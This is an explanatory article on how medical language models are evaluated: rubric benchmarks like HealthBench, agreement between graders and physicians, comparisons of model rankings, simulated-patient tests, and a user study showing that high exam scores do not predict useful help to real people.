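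1. Physicians read a conversation that ends with a user's message and write criteria for a good reply. Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes something harmful.
2. The model under test writes the reply.
3. A grader, officially GPT-4.1, reads the conversation, the reply and a criterion, and decides whether the reply meets it.
4. A program adds the points for every criterion met and divides by the total of the positive points.

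The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, and a negative average counts as zero. Here is an invented rubric for the man's message, with the marks given to a reply that says he probably has gout, explains it well, tells him to see a doctor that day, and suggests ibuprofen in the meantime.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Advises seeing a doctor the same day because the joint may be infected | +10 | Yes |
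| Asks about kidney disease, stomach ulcers and blood thinners | +7 | No |
| Names gout as the likeliest cause | +5 | Yes |
| Explains in plain words what causes the pain | +3 | Yes |
| Recommends ibuprofen without asking about those risks | −8 | Yes |

The reply earns 10 of 25 points, or 40%. The one-word answer "gout" would earn 20%. A reply that asked about his kidneys, named and explained gout, and never mentioned a doctor would earn 60%, although it left out the most important advice. The total therefore doesn't show whether a model missed something dangerous or several minor things. *ClinConsensus* deals with part of this problem by giving no credit to a reply that meets fewer than ten of a case's 30 criteria.

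### How well the graders agree

OpenAI checked its grader on 34 criteria that several physicians had validated and that apply to many conversations. It used macro-F1, which averages how well the grader identifies met and unmet criteria, so a grader can't score well by always giving the more common verdict. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, compared with about 0.5 for random marking. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an independent study, repeated the check on 3,000 replies and got 0.707.

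GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but the physicians did not agree very well. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of the physicians' marks in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). Two physicians marking the same reply on the same criterion disagreed about 22% of the time. Since they marked 77% of criteria as met, they would disagree about 35% of the time by chance alone. That gives a kappa of roughly 0.4, compared with 0.61 for the German physicians who marked short answers and about 0.96 for the NBME's markers.

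Disagreement among physicians was highest, at 30%, on whether a reply should have asked for missing information, and was 26% on whether a reply properly handled referral to emergency care. Rubrics cover these parts of clinical work, which short answers leave out, but these are also the parts physicians find hardest to mark consistently.

### What current models score

Scores on HealthBench rose quickly at first. In a chart from OpenAI, GPT-4o scored 32.0% and GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored 67.2%. On the hardest conversations, the same two models scored 0.0% and 46.2%. By November 2026, the benchmark had largely stopped separating models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that selects medical benchmarks, ran eight models on it, from GPT-6 Astra to the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B. The standard deviation of their scores was at most 4 points, so the project dropped HealthBench. The scores were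 close together but had not reached the project's threshold for saturation. This could happen if the remaining points depend on criteria that physicians dispute, though *InclusionMed* did not test that explanation.

The project kept a successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 tasks from clinicians' conversations with a chatbot. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) report in *MDIA* that physicians who wrote their own replies to these tasks scored 43.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 48.1%. *InclusionMed* reports later models' scores by type of task.

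| Type of task | Median of ten leading models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 69.1 | 82.0 |
| Medical understanding | 60.5 | 63.7 |
| Evidence-based medicine | 58.7 | 62.4 |
| Clinical decision-making | 55.5 | 63.6 |
| Safety and ethics | 48.8 | 62.5 |
| Medical calculation | 47.0 | 56.3 |

The figures for communication and calculation come from few tasks. *InclusionMed* sorted the criteria into eight categories by what they assess, and the models did worst at gathering and clarifying information. The median model earned 66% of the weight on those criteria, and seven of the ten models scored lowest in that category.

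These scores don't show that the models are better doctors than the physicians they outscored. The physicians wrote a reply to each task, and a busy doctor's reply probably leaves out points that a colleague would list as desirable.

### Five difficult scenarios

*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) used fewer cases and more detailed rubrics. Practising clinicians wrote five scenarios, including a cardiac arrest during brain surgery and a ruptured aorta at a hospital without a vascular surgeon. They drafted an ideal answer to each and broke the answers into 184 separate criteria, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). A second clinician reviewed each rubric. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 47% of the available weight, GPT 5.4 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%.

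| Weight of the criterion | Number of criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27% | 34% | 45% |
| 4 | 21 | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32% | 32% | 42% |

The models met the trivial criteria and missed most of the critical ones, which Ismail and colleagues call an inversion of clinical priority. But the models did about as well on critical criteria as on those of weight 3 and 4. The contrast comes from ten trivial criteria, which probably concern mostly layout and style. The models seem to have handled presentation well but missed most of the medical content at every level of importance.

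The low scores are also partly due to selection, because the researchers kept only scenarios on which the three models averaged below 60%. Of the 108 critical criteria, 55 were missed by all three models, but 33 of those 55 belong to a single scenario, about a woman pregnant with twins who has severe asthma and pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy). In the other four scenarios, 22 of the 70 critical criteria (31%) were missed by all three models.

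Some of the misses are clear mistakes. In a patient admitted with heart failure, a blood marker of fluid overload had fallen from 1240 to 680, but no model used this as evidence against continuing overload. The pregnancy scenario is more debatable. The models ruled out labetalol, a blood-pressure drug that can narrow the airways, because the woman had asthma. The rubric required them to call asthma a relative contraindication and weigh the risk against the benefit. The American prescribing information lists bronchial asthma as a contraindication, without calling it relative, so a doctor could defend the models' answer.

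When language models graded with these rubrics, GPT, Gemini and Claude each agreed with the clinicians on 93% to 95% of 552 marks. Because the clinicians marked about 38% of the criteria as met, this corresponds to a kappa of nearly 0.9, far above the figure for HealthBench physicians. Narrow criteria such as "states that labetalol is a relative contraindication" probably explain part of the difference. Agreement was also higher because the researchers sent a mark back to the clinician whenever at least two of the three models disputed it.

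### Subjective criteria and long answers

Critics object that rubrics bring back the subjectivity that exam boards adopted multiple choice to remove. Another clinician might have written the opposite of the labetalol criterion, for example. Grading adds a second layer of judgement, and Ren and colleagues found that two graders scored the same answers 17 points apart. A persuasive style may also mislead the grader. Ajmal and colleagues gave language models the correct diagnosis, a rubric and 142 outputs that clinicians had scored as failures. GPT-4o-mini passed 48% of them, and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B passed every one it validly scored. Both are small, old models, and stronger graders may do better.

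Exam answer keys and rubrics both depend on somebody's judgement, but a rubric sets out each judgement so that readers can dispute it, whereas an answer key's judgements are made in private. Random grading errors also add little noise to the average score. If a grader erred at random on a fifth of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, chance would shift the average by less than a point. The errors would still narrow the measured gaps between models, as they do for short answers, and averaging does not remove systematic errors.

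Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians' disagreements come mostly from the particular case. The marker's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so strict and lenient markers are a small part of the problem. Gaps and ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Benchmark writers could fill the gaps, but this would reduce disagreement only slightly because gaps and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation. It would also remove the cases that test whether a model asks for missing information.

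The complaint about length is easier to answer. If most criteria add points, a reply that mentions everything will score higher, but a patient may not find the one sentence that matters. Criteria that subtract points help only when someone has foreseen the mistake. HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts its scores for length. Cruz and Rey-Blanco tested a system made by their employer, TietAI, and shortened its average reply from 4,383 to 2,789 characters between two versions. With GPT-5.4 as the grader, the score rose from 61.7% to 62.7%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it apparently fell from 67.7% to 65.9%. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but the choice of grader would have changed which version a developer preferred. How much to penalise length is also a subjective choice, though the penalty is visible to everyone.

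### Whether checkable and open tasks rank models alike

Warner and colleagues divided the 30 benchmarks in *Medmarks* by how they can be graded. Software can grade 19 of them, including multiple-choice questions and medical calculations. Language models grade the other 11, which are open-ended tasks such as HealthBench and patients' questions about medication. The researchers ranked models by win rate, roughly the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. Eight leading models appear in the published rankings for both groups.

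| Model | Rank on checkable tasks | Rank on open tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6 | 5 |
| Baichuan M3 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | 4 |

The eight models' rankings on checkable and open tasks have a rank correlation of −0.14, and a model's place in one ranking hardly predicts its place in the other. Their win rates on the checkable tasks range only from 59% to 66%, so some of the disagreement may be noise. Adding the four weaker models that were tested on the open tasks raises the correlation to about 0.5, so checkable tasks can still separate strong models from weak ones.

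The graders may have affected the open ranking. An OpenAI model graded every open task, usually alongside a model from another company, and OpenAI's models took three of the top four places. Graders often favour models from their own family. However, a Gemini model was the second grader on many tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview still fell to seventh. Baichuan M3 is better evidence that open and checkable tasks measure different things. Its developers built it by giving Qwen3 235B further medical training, and it beat the original on open tasks, 57% to 52%, while scoring about the same on checkable ones.

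### From examination questions to conversation

Even a well-graded open-ended question differs from talking to a patient. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, measured the difference by giving models the same 2,000 cases, most of them from MedQA, in several formats. Their method, CRAFT-MD, uses one language model to play the patient and others to help with grading. When GPT-4 read the full vignette, it chose the right diagnosis from a list in 82% of cases and named it without a list in about 49%. When it had to question the simulated patient and then name the diagnosis without a list, it was right in 26%.

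Harvard Medical School reports that all four models tested did well on examination-style questions and worse in conversation. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* found a similar drop on board questions for neurosurgeons. Removing the options and removing the ready-made patient history each lowered GPT-4's performance considerably, but an open question with a checkable answer captures only the effect of removing the options. That effect also includes errors on any questions that became ambiguous without their options, and the models are now old.

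### What happened when people used the models

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about real users. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios of everyday illness and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a sensible person should consider. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual source at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses.

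| Who answered | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used their usual sources had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used a model, and they chose the right course of action about as often. The models failed to mention a relevant condition in 27% to 34% of conversations, often because the user had left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Many users also failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third were correct.

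To see whether examination scores predicted these results, Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The scores were largely unrelated to how people did with the models, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. This is strong evidence that a high score does not guarantee useful help, but weaker evidence that scores cannot predict it at all. Three models are too few to show whether models with higher scores give better help, and one scenario had only six matching questions.

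Simulated patients were a poor substitute for people. When GPT-4o played the participants, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the humans did, and the scenarios it did poorly on were not the ones people did poorly on. CRAFT-MD's results may therefore overstate how well a model would do with a real patient, who may forget things or misunderstand questions. Bean and colleagues' participants were not ill either, and someone in real pain might describe the symptoms better or worse.

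### What newer systems have changed

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and did not test models that reason at length, so their figures do not describe current systems. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared a newer system, AI co-clinician, with primary care physicians, using rubrics written for each case. Both scored 92% on triage. The system scored lower than the physicians on taking a history (80% against 93%), treatment (69% against 88%) and asking about past illnesses (39% against 92%).

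Without its planning component, the same system scored only 57% on triage and 22% on treatment. How developers build a system around a model can therefore greatly affect performance, and testing the model alone would not show this.

In *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulation of psychiatric interviews, eight experts outscored the strongest medical model by an average of 37 points on five objective measures of clinical skill. The best models matched or beat the experts on expressed empathy, diagnostic rigour and treatment choice, but not on the professionalism of the interview.

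Better questioning would address only the first of the two losses that Bean and colleagues found. The model suggested a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but participants named one in at most 34.5% of their answers, so about half of the useful suggestions were lost after the model made them. A rubric that marks the model's reply cannot detect this second loss, because it happens when the patient decides what to believe.
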